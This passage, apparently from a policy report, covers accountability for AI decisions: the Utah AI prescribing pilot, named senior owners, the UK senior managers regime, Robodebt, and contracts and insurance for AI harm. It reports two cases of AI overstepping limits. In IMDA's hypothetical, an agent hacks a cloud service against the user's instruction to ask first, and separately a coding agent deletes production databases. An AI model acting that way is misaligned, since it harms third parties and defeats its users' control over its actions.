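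All these results come from the first stage, in which a physician could stop any bad renewal, and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the reviews. The pilot was still in that stage seven months after launch, so it hasn't yet tested what happens when physicians withdraw. Doctronic's founders have described checking about 10% of cases after the first stage, as Fortune (2026) also reports, but the agreement requires a physician to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. The original term ended in October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision by the state.

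The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement too late, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) declined, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. In a newer pilot, Nolla Health's program prescribes acne creams, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). This arrangement is closer to an independent audit than to a company's review of itself.

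### Who answers to a patient in Utah

Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the program, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk" of harm to patients. The state requires companies in the scheme to insure themselves against harm caused by AI or show that they can pay for it. It also forbids broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm in their terms. Patients keep every legal remedy they had before.

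It is less clear whom a patient could hold to account. Each prescription carries a physician's name, and the state's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this person as an accountable practitioner whose licensing standards are unchanged. Yet under the agreement, the licensing authority won't discipline a physician who was only the named prescriber on a renewal. That is fair, since nobody should lose a licence over a case they never saw, but it means the patient learns very little from the name on the prescription. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether the company would be held responsible as a signing doctor is. She also called the contract murky on this point in a journal commentary described in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing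 pilot*. The state has since updated the terms to clarify liability.

Doctronic could remove most of the doubt by promising in writing to pay for harm from any renewal its program authorises, whether or not a physician was at fault. A patient probably couldn't enforce the statement "We will take the risk", which was made in an interview.

### Does paying for harm make it acceptable?

An organisation that pays for every error may come to treat errors as an ordinary expense. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a similar effect on a small scale. When six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have come to regard lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

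Many companies respond to costs by reducing them. But an insurer that considers only money will leave 36,500 wrong decisions in place every year if removing the errors would cost $20 million a year and paying for them costs $18.25 million. Under Calabresi's approach, that result would be acceptable if the payments covered the whole harm, but a patient who lost months of health could reasonably say that no payment covers that loss.

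This is why aggregate responsibility needs a harm limit as well as a reserve. A company that exceeds the limit has to stop or change the system even if it can easily afford the compensation. The UK's power to withdraw an authorisation works this way, and a company cannot avoid withdrawal by paying.

### Blaming an organisation

Compensation may also fail to satisfy people who want someone to blame. *Why Do People Sue Doctors?* (Vincent, Young and Phillips, 1994) reports a survey of 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical care. Besides money, they wanted to get an explanation, to make staff face what they had done, and to prevent the same thing from happening to others. An organisation can explain what happened and prevent a repeat, but if nobody reviewed the decision, it has no member of staff to answer for it.

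One reply is that people can blame the organisation itself. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge the options, and has enough control to choose between them. They defend the idea that the company is more than its members by showing that its judgments can differ from most of theirs. Imagine three managers who will release a program only if its tests were sound and its stop control works:

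| | Were the tests sound? | Does the stop work? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's procedure is to vote on each question and act on the answers, it will release the program, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. It would be odd to blame the two who opposed the release, or to blame only the one who supported it. The company made the decision through a procedure that it could have designed differently. List and Pettit think individuals can still be to blame for their own part.

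The argument works well for a careless release, but not for harm that nobody in the company could have foreseen, because the company then lacked the understanding that List and Pettit require. It also doesn't show that blaming a company will feel like enough. A fine falls on shareholders who may know nothing about the program, and the company can't feel ashamed.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener considers harm that nobody could foresee. He assumes that nobody is responsible for some of the harm AI causes, and asks whether a person can *take* responsibility for it by saying so, much as people create a permission by giving consent. He argues that people can make themselves answerable for the harm, before or after it happens, and that they then owe the victims a response. He rejects an earlier proposal that military commanders should accept blame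 and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do.

Taking responsibility voluntarily fits aggregate responsibility better than blame does. An insurer that couldn't have foreseen an error doesn't deserve punishment for it, but it can still commit to explaining the error, apologising and putting it right, and the patient can then hold it to that commitment. Kiener writes about people, so applying the argument to companies depends on something like List and Pettit's view. It also leaves the choice with the company, and companies with the most to answer for have the strongest reason to say nothing.

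### Harm that nobody counts

The most practical objection is that firms may not count harm they don't pay for. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question by comparing 1,901 incidents of harm involving AI with what the companies behind them had disclosed in filings to the US markets regulator before and after each incident. These filings must include risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements in them.

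In half of the incidents, the harm was of a type that the company never disclosed. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only about 1% led a company to mention the incident in revised filings. Filings disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that the filings record the risks companies face and leave out harm to other people.

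The method favoured the companies, because a general warning about a type of risk counted as disclosure. Even when the researchers counted any mention of any harm by AI, 26% of incidents remained uncovered. Language models did most of the coding, though they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. The larger limitation is that filings for investors aren't meant to record harm to the public. A company could keep careful internal figures on people it had wronged and have no duty to include them in its filings, so the study can't show what companies count internally.

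It still gives good reason to doubt that a voluntary promise alone will produce honest figures. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could make such harm matter to investors by holding companies answerable for it. They also cite evidence that publication can change behaviour, as injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so patients still won't be able to compare the harm a company causes with the limit it published.

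## Naming the senior person who answers for the system

An insurer can publish a harm limit, fund a reserve and hire an auditor, and still have nobody responsible for switching the program off when harm exceeds the limit. When the auditor reports a breach, the board asks the claims department. The claims department says the program belongs to the technology department, which replies that it only runs what the claims department chose. Both departments can be right, and the program keeps deciding 10,000 claims a day while they work out who is responsible.

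### Decisions that nobody owns

Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, describes in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) how organisations come to work like this, and calls the result an *accountability sink*. An airline passenger who loses a seat to overbooking complains to the person at the gate, who didn't write the policy and can't depart from it. The people who wrote it never meet the passenger. In 1999, the airline KLM put 440 squirrels through a shredder at Amsterdam's airport because they had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a government instruction, and the officials who issued it didn't have to carry it out.

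Davies argues that people are accountable for a decision only as far as they can change it. In an accountability sink, anger about a decision stops with people who can do nothing about it, and so does information about the harm. This can happen unintentionally, because managers write rules for good reasons, such as treating customers alike, and a side effect is that nobody owns the decision, which suits most of the people involved.

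An automated program is an even more effective accountability sink than a rule book, because a gate agent might bend a rule. Aggregate responsibility can also become one if the insurer pays claimants from a central fund and no executive's budget or job depends on the total. To prevent that, the insurer has to name one senior person who answers for the system.

### What the owner signs

The best owner is usually the executive who decides what the system is for and benefits from the savings. For the insurer, that is the head of claims, because the head of technology can keep the program running but can't decide to pay more claims. Two joint owners could each assume that the other was acting. A single owner also gives investigators somewhere to start when many people contributed to a harm, though the owner isn't necessarily to blame for all of it. A deputy covers absences and has full power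 to stop the program, but can't accept more risk.

The owner then accepts the remaining risk in writing. In the earlier example, 44 wrong decisions a day still get past the monitoring team, so the head of claims would sign for about 16,000 wrong decisions a year, costing claimants about $8 million. The head of claims would also sign for the harm limit at which the program must stop. The signature is useful partly because few people could give it without asking whether the figures could be lower. The document should also identify the law that permits the system, the groups with the highest error rates, and any expert who advised against release.

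US federal agencies have long done something similar for computer security. Under guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, a senior *authorising official* accepts the risk of running a system before it goes into operation. A representative can do the preparatory work but can't sign the authorisation. Authorisations traditionally expired after three years, but agencies that monitor a system continuously can now replace the fixed term with ongoing review.

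The owner needs money as well as the authority to suspend the program. Reviewing every claim by hand while the program is off would cost the insurer about $187,000 a week, and a head of claims without the staff or money for that will find reasons to leave the program on. The insurer should set the budget aside in advance, or agree to pay doubtful claims during a suspension. The owner also needs the power to have the system changed, which may require a contract that lets the insurer refuse the provider's updates.

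The owner should receive reports at least monthly. These should compare the measured harm with the figure in the signed acceptance and cover appeals, complaints and near misses. The auditor should send its findings straight to the owner and the board, because managers whose targets depend on the program have reason to soften bad news.

The acceptance should expire after perhaps a year, or sooner if the provider changes the model, the insurer uses it for new kinds of claim, or harm passes the limit. The program then stops unless the owner signs again. Otherwise, an old acceptance can stay in force because nobody reviews it. Renewal, like approval, can become a habit, so the owner should have to write down what the past year's measurements showed and what changed as a result.

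An owner who leaves should hand over a list of open faults, postponed repairs and unresolved complaints. The successor might get 30 days to check the figures and then either sign the acceptance or suspend the program. The departing owner's superior can hold the acceptance until then, so the system always has an owner.

### The UK's senior managers regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that bank executives had benefited from an "accountability firewall" between themselves and misconduct below them. The Senior Managers Regime followed, covering banks from 2016 and most other financial firms by the end of 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces it, together with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) for banks and insurers.

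Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a *statement of responsibilities*, which lists what that person answers for. Firms also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together so they can spot gaps before anything goes wrong. When someone new takes over, the firm must take reasonable steps to give them the information they need for the job.

To hold a senior manager responsible for a firm's breach, the regulator must prove that:

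1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement
2. the person was a senior manager at the time
3. the activity was part of what they were responsible for managing
4. they didn't take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from occurring or continuing.

Parliament originally required the manager to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it reversed that rule before regulators had used it.

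Senior managers also have personal conduct rules. One requires them to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control. Another allows them to delegate only to an appropriate person, whose work they must then oversee. Because the rule requires a person, a senior manager would struggle to argue that they had properly delegated a responsibility to a program.

The regulators told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they didn't require firms to create a senior role just for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says attention will therefore tend to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs the technology, and the chief risk officer. But Addleshaw Goddard doubts that an executive in charge of insurance claims or credit applications could escape responsibility by pointing to either of them. This supports making the head of claims the owner.

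### As AI takes over more of the decision

In *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (FCA, 2026), Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the FCA, examines how AI could change consumer finance by 2030, at the request of the FCA's board. He describes five levels of autonomy, summarised in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. He judges that the regime still works well at the first three, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026).

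| Level | Who does what | The regime at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A person uses AI as a tool | Works well |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | Works well |
| Consultant | The AI recommends and the person decides | Works well |
| Approver | The AI prepares or starts an action and the person authorises it | Accountability may be harder to show |
| Observer | The AI acts within agreed limits and the person monitors outcomes | Accountability may be harder to show |

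The difficulty begins at the approver level, where a person still authorises each action. That fits the evidence that approvers miss many errors.

No respondent to Mills wanted the accountability model itself to change. Mills agrees, and says that individuals remain accountable "even where aspects of model behaviour, performance and change sit outside their direct control". This makes better sense as a statement about the decision to rely on the model, because taken literally it conflicts with the principle that blame requires control. An executive can't control how a supplier alters a model, but can refuse to use one that changes without notice.

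Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that Mills saw a case for clearer guidance on reasonable steps, supported by tools for testing and monitoring AI. Mills also expects firms to show good outcomes through continuous monitoring instead of a single check before release. A senior manager's sign-off from two years ago would therefore be weak evidence that they are taking reasonable steps today.

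Eight days after the review, the UK government published its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group wrote it as independent advisers, and the government accepted all their recommendations, according to Stevens & Bolton's *AI Adoption Plan* (2026). The government's plan asks regulators to explain how existing rules, including the senior managers regime, apply to common uses of AI and AI agents. It also proposes a scheme to certify AI suppliers, but firms would remain responsible for managing the risks of using certified products. For payments by agents, it calls for a legal framework that assigns accountability unambiguously but doesn't specify who would be accountable.

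The Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. The FCA responded on 19 October with examples of good and poor practice, including 20 short case studies (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms released AI tools before deciding who governed them, so staff had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged. Senior managers should understand and reduce the AI risks in their own areas, with expert help where necessary. A firm should also be able to name who oversees its AI day to day and who is ultimately accountable (Mondaq, *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

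The examples create no new expectations, and Rundle (2026) complains in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Executives still have no figure for how much testing is enough.

The FCA was blunter about AI agents on 24 November, saying that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even when another company supplies the agent (Infosecurity Magazine, *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*). Firms must also show that they understand the systems they use and how much autonomy those systems have. Most firms probably haven't yet had to do this for an agent that decides by itself. In a survey covered in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support human decisions.

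The UK government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability strong, according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. Faster approval of appointments should do little harm. Less detailed statements of responsibilities would do more harm, because the regulator needs that detail to prove who was in charge.

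### Named officials in government

Governments also name accountable officials, though usually no outside regulator can fine them. In Canada, one senior official answers for each automated decision system. Since 2024, Australian federal agencies have had to name officials accountable for carrying out the government's AI policy. A version of the policy that took effect in December 2025 also requires an owner for each use of AI it covers. This is an improvement because an official who answers for a whole agency's AI policy may never have examined a particular system. Large British government projects have a *senior responsible owner*, whom parliamentary committees can question directly.

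New Zealand's guidance on information-security risk calls for more senior people to accept larger risks. A service or project manager can accept the smallest risks, and a business owner somewhat larger ones. Serious risks go to the senior leadership team, and the most serious to the chief executive. This prevents a project manager from accepting a serious risk to meet a deadline, provided that somebody else rates the risk.

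### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years without a lawful basis, even though ministers and department heads were in charge of it. It began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits by comparing the income people had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread those totals evenly across the fortnights.

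Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and received benefits from January to June. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The calculation then shows A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight when she truthfully reported none.

Before Robodebt, compliance staff looked into such mismatches and could ask employers for payslips before the government claimed a debt. The scheme removed that step and left people to disprove the figures themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the system calculated the debt from the average. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

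The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a court case. The Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion or more against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund the money, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

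In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, helped prepare a proposal in which the Cabinet was told that no change in the law was necessary.

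The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. It also found that Alan Tudge, a later human services minister, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Both men rejected these findings. The Commission wrote that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, "did nothing of substance" when she was faced with evidence that averaging was illegal.

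The formal consequences were light compared with the harm. The ministers had already lost office in the 2022 election. Campbell resigned from a senior defence post soon after the report. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and her successor Renée Leon, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. It could impose penalties such as fines and demotions only on those still in the public service. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

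Robodebt shows that giving someone a title doesn't ensure that warnings are acted on. Two departments shared the scheme, and the people who received warnings could set them aside. A tribunal member ruled in 2017 that averaging income couldn't prove a debt, but the government didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the point. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the same opinion in a draft, but the Department of Social Services never asked for a final version.

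If the scheme had required yearly acceptance, someone would have had to certify three or four times that it was lawful, at least once after the 2017 ruling and again after the draft opinion. An official determined to protect the scheme might have signed anyway, but would have found it much harder to say later that the question belonged to another department.

### Can an executive answer for a system they don't understand?

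A head of claims can't follow the calculations inside a large model, and sometimes nobody can. A named owner might therefore become a scapegoat, much like an operator in a moral crumple zone. But an executive who doesn't know enough to accept the risk can refuse to sign off on using the system, which an operator usually can't do.

Taking reasonable steps can fairly require the owner to know what the system is for, which law permits it, how often it is wrong and for whom, and whether the stop control works. It doesn't require the owner to understand the model's mathematics. The owner should also seek independent advice, read complaints, and act quickly on bad results. Freshfields, a law firm, expects regulators to consider an executive's knowledge of AI when they judge whether the executive took reasonable steps.

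Addleshaw Goddard gives a harder example. A senior manager approves a tool that tested well, knowing it may sometimes behave unexpectedly, and adds imperfect safeguards. The tool cuts the wait for a decision from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as before. The other 5% suffer serious harm. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable for approving the tool, but thinks the current rules don't settle the question.

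Those arguments get weaker the longer the failures continue. The duty covers continuing breaches, so the regulator can also ask what the manager did once the failures appeared. At 10,000 decisions a day, the tool would harm 500 people daily, and a manager who waited a month would have let it harm 15,000. A harm limit signed in advance protects a careful manager because it records what risk they accepted and when they promised to stop the tool.

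The closest real case involved an ordinary computer system. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new platform, and many lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly checked whether its main supplier was ready to run the platform. He should have pressed for better evidence that the supplier was ready, though nobody expected him to read its code. It is reasonable to ask the same of the senior person responsible for an AI system that only its provider can inspect.

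Such penalties are rare. The other prominent one from the regime's first seven years was a 2018 fine of about £642,000 for Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. That was personal misconduct and didn't involve a failed system. American prosecutors also often don't charge individuals. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 that let companies avoid conviction, and found that prosecutors had charged officers or employees in only about a third of the cases.

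These records make mass scapegoating by regulators look unlikely, though they leave out executives whose employers quietly dismissed them. The opposite worry is that a duty so rarely enforced changes little. In a PRA review published in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, but the firms were answering their own regulator.

An organisation can still treat an owner unfairly by overruling them but leaving their name on the system. If the head of claims wants to suspend the program and the chief executive refuses, the chief executive should have to sign the acceptance instead.

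## Dividing the loss between provider, deployer and insurer

An executive who signs for a system's remaining risk still has to know where the money to pay a claim will come from. Someone harmed by an automated decision will usually claim against the deployer, because that is the organisation they dealt with. If the fault lay in a model or tool the deployer bought, the deployer can try to recover its money by claiming against its supplier, asking a court to make another party contribute, or claiming on its own insurance. In 2026 all three are harder than many deployers probably assume.

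### Who controls what

"The provider" of an AI agent is often several companies. IMDA's working group in Singapore sorted the parties by what each can control:

| Party | Controls | Doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, limits on what the model will do | How customers use the model |
| Tooling provider | The software through which an agent clicks, searches or pays | When the agent uses it |
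| Platform provider | Which models and applications it hosts | The agents customers build there |
| System provider | The finished agent, including its standing instructions, tools and approval steps | How far customers rely on it |
| Deployer | Purpose, permissions, monitoring | Faults inside the model |
| End user | Instructions, and any approvals the agent asks for | The agent's design |
| Outsider | Almost nothing | Everything above |

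One company can hold several of these roles. Each party further down the chain generally knows more about how people will use the agent but has less control over the model's basic behaviour. Some faults arise only when components are combined, and a developer may test a model thoroughly without ever connecting it to the memory, tools and records that a deployer adds later.

### What a supply contract can do

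A *warranty* is a promise about the product. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's loss if a stated event happens, often including legal costs. A *disclaimer* removes a promise or responsibility the supplier might otherwise have, and a *liability cap* sets the most one party can owe the other.

To recover a loss from its supplier, a deployer usually has to identify a promise in the contract, show that the supplier broke it, and then show that the contract doesn't exclude that kind of loss. The liability cap matters only after that, so it isn't a reliable estimate of what the deployer will recover.

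Contracts can also prevent losses. IMDA's group imagined a company whose agents buy goods all week while staff review the purchases only once a week. The company could negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within seven days, so that staff could still undo the bad purchases they find.

But a contract generally binds only the parties to it, a rule lawyers call *privity*. aicentral's *The coverage gap* describes a claim for more than $110 million against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. Google's AI-written search summaries included a made-up lawsuit against Wolf River by the state's attorney general, and the company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. A disclaimer accepted by the person who ran the search wouldn't defeat that claim.

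A disclaimer can still affect an outsider indirectly. IMDA's group thought it might influence whether the supplier owed a duty of care, or how far that duty extended. The group also worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with all the risk.

In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and courts can refuse to enforce other unreasonable exclusions in standard terms. EM Law (2026) warns suppliers against applying an AI disclaimer to a whole platform when only one feature uses AI, because a customer might challenge it. Such a challenge will be harder for a large company that negotiated its contract.

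### The providers' terms in 2026

In the May 2025 version of its agreement with business customers, OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, and otherwise supplies them "as is". The customer alone must judge whether the output is accurate enough for its purpose. Neither side can generally recover indirect losses such as lost profits, and OpenAI's total liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Neither limit applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary of the 2026 agreement, gives the same 12-month cap.

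The indemnities in the 2025 agreement favour OpenAI. OpenAI covers claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property, while the customer covers claims related to any application it builds on those services. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so if a bank's customer sues OpenAI over an agent the bank built, OpenAI may be able to pass the whole claim to the bank.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf, and for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Customers therefore bear the loss if that oversight fails. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that businesses using OpenAI's customer-facing Business Agents must also give up certain claims against OpenAI arising from those agents.

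Other suppliers have similar terms. ConductAtlas reports a 12-month cap at Anthropic too, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for trial features to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is less. Reworked finds the same approach at Microsoft and Google. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes terms from the bank Chase that hold the deployer responsible even if an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it".

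On 9 November 2026 Dickinson Wright reported that one of the biggest builders of AI had updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The wording matches Meta's proposed Commercial Terms, as quoted in National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. But Meta had paused those terms on 6 November, before they took effect, and its existing terms remain in force, according to TradingPedia's *Meta Delays Rollout of Planned Commercial Terms Revision* (2026).

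The clause may well return. Meta's *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026) says Meta will discuss revised terms further in early 2027, but the objections it describes are about Meta's web crawlers, not liability for AI errors. Meta did not pause its separate Business AI Terms. According to National Law Review, those terms mean that a business whose Meta agent misstates a refund policy on WhatsApp could face the customer's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence.

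### The firm in the middle

Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt. Today, a company that bought its chatbot on standard terms would probably owe its customer the money in the same situation and have little claim on the supplier. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), the buyer is likely to bear the risk under many such agreements when an agent approves the wrong payment or misprices a product.

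Suppose a lender pays $200,000 a year for the model behind its fraud agent. The provider changes the model one weekend, and the agent wrongly freezes 2,600 accounts, causing an average loss of $500 per account. The lender owes its customers $1.3 million. A court that could divide the loss freely would put 80% on the provider, for releasing an untested change, and 20% on the lender, for failing to monitor the agent.

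| Rule | Provider pays | Lender pays | Lender's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by fault | $1,040,000 | $260,000 | 20% |
| Cap of 12 months' fees | $200,000 | $1,100,000 | 85% |
| Cap of $1,000 on a trial feature | $1,000 | $1,299,000 | 99.9% |
| Disclaimer excludes the claim | $0 | $1,300,000 | 100% |

The second row shows an optimistic case for the lender, in which it can prove that the provider broke a promise and the payments to customers don't count as indirect loss.

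The lender might instead ask a court for a *contribution*, the share that one wrongdoer can recover from another when both are liable for the same damage. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a court set that share according to each party's responsibility. But the lender can recover only if the provider is also liable to the lender's customers, which is doubtful if the provider owed them no duty of care. The Act also doesn't override express contract terms that restrict contribution, so the lender may have given up the right in its contract.

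Providers have a reasonable argument for caps. A company that charges $200,000 doesn't know, as the customer does, whether the customer will use the model to freeze accounts or write newsletters. This argument is good for risks that come from a particular use, but much weaker for a change to the model itself, which the lender could neither see nor test. With the cap in place, the provider owes $200,000 whether the lender loses $1.3 million or $130 million, so it has little financial reason to prevent the larger loss.

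A better contract would treat the two risks differently. If the lender negotiated a liability cap of five times its annual fees for harm caused by unannounced changes, the provider would pay $1 million in the example and the lender $300,000. A deployer can also buy the finished work instead of the software. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from generative AI to AI agents* describes contracts in which the vendor runs the agent itself and remains responsible for the quality of the service. The vendor will presumably charge for the extra risk, and small customers may be unable to get either arrangement.

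### An agent that breaks into a server

IMDA's group tested the legal rules on a hypothetical case involving people with no contract to rely on. Company Y sells a personal assistant agent that can operate a computer. The terms warn that the agent may act unexpectedly, and they make users responsible for what it does. Alice, a user, tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact action. She then tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight.

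The agent needs a document containing Alice's details, which she stores with a cloud company, Z. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. The attack prolongs the outage and exposes other people's files, and some of those people have their identities stolen. The agent recognised in its written reasoning that it should have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

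Z and the identity-theft victims could have trouble establishing each element of a negligence claim, starting with duty. The group agreed that harm to them was foreseeable but doubted that Y's relationship with them was close enough to create a duty, since a duty to everyone an agent might hack would cover nearly the whole world. One possible answer was that companies selling products at scale are already expected to keep them secure.

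The question of carelessness depends on what each party could have done:

- The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and told customers how often it fails to ask for confirmation.
- The tooling provider's software worked as designed, but it might have blocked a website already known to be harmful.
- Y could have tested how the agent behaves when it meets an obstacle, and built in an approval step.
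- Alice had to take only the care expected of a "reasonable non-technical user". She had asked for confirmation, and watching the agent all night would have defeated its purpose.
- Z had industry-standard security, though a court might one day expect such companies to guard against agents in particular.

The claim against Y looks the most promising. Alice's safeguard was only an instruction, which the agent could ignore. Y could have made the software require her permission before the agent used new credentials or entered a restricted system. A general warning that agents sometimes misbehave is a poor substitute for that control.

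Causation would still be difficult to prove. The agent's written reasoning suggests that a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference, but a court couldn't fully rely on it. The defendants could also argue that hacking is too strange a result of booking a class to be foreseeable. The group accepted that the harm might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care. Under negligence law, Z and the other victims would then bear the loss themselves.

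Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the agent caused their loss and, under some versions, that it was defective. The law could make the model developer, system provider and deployer jointly liable, so that a victim could claim from any of them. The company that paid would then seek contributions from the others, perhaps according to how much each controlled. Because these disputes could be slow and technical, another version would choose one company to pay first, based on its finances or its closeness to the victim. The group thought this choice would be hard.

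Members disagreed about whether strict liability suits agents. Supporters thought it would encourage companies to limit what their agents can do. Critics raised the risks of open-ended liability and careless users, and objected that the rule treats a company with good safeguards the same as one with none. This last objection is overstated, because good safeguards should reduce accidents and therefore payments. Other members replied that even a careful company knew its agent was unpredictable when it released it.

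Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken every precaution a court would expect pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it has no financial incentive to consider releasing the agent more narrowly. Strict liability would create one by making the company pay for that harm.

The group considered compromises, such as limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. A one-step rule could compensate Z, the cloud company the agent hacked directly, and leave out the people whose identities criminals stole, because the agent reached them only through Z.

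### What insurance covers

Until recently, many ordinary policies covered harm by AI simply because nothing in them excluded it. Such "silent" cover is now shrinking. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* and Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describe the US market:

| Policy | What it normally covers | Position on AI in 2026 |
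|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage and advertising claims by outsiders | Since January, insurers can add standard exclusions for generative AI |
| Professional liability | Mistakes in professional work | Some insurers exclude work that used generative AI |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against executives over how they ran the company | Some insurers have sought to exclude all claims involving AI |
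| Cyber | Break-ins, lost data and some fraud | Leading insurers expressly cover AI, often up to a low limit |

An insurer may not be using an exclusion it has filed. AIG told a regulator that it had no plans to apply its exclusion immediately, according to aicentral. An exclusion's reach also depends on how it defines AI. A program like nH Predict, which projects a number of days, might fall outside an exclusion for generative AI, though aicentral interprets the standard wording as broad enough to include automated decision tools. nH Predict would almost certainly fall within W. R. Berkley's exclusion, which applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

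Removing human review can also weaken an insurance claim. National Law Review gives the example of an AI notetaker that invents a detail in a patient's record. If a doctor reads the note and misses the error, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim, which professional insurance should cover. If the note goes into a prescription with no human involved, it is less clear that any professional made a mistake.

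Cyber insurance has a similar problem. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine points out that the agent used valid credentials, while many cyber policies are written for losses caused by an intruder. It also warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might find that only $500,000 applies to AI. In the lender's case, that $500,000 would reduce the $1.1 million left by the provider's cap to $600,000, if the policy covered a wrongly frozen account at all.

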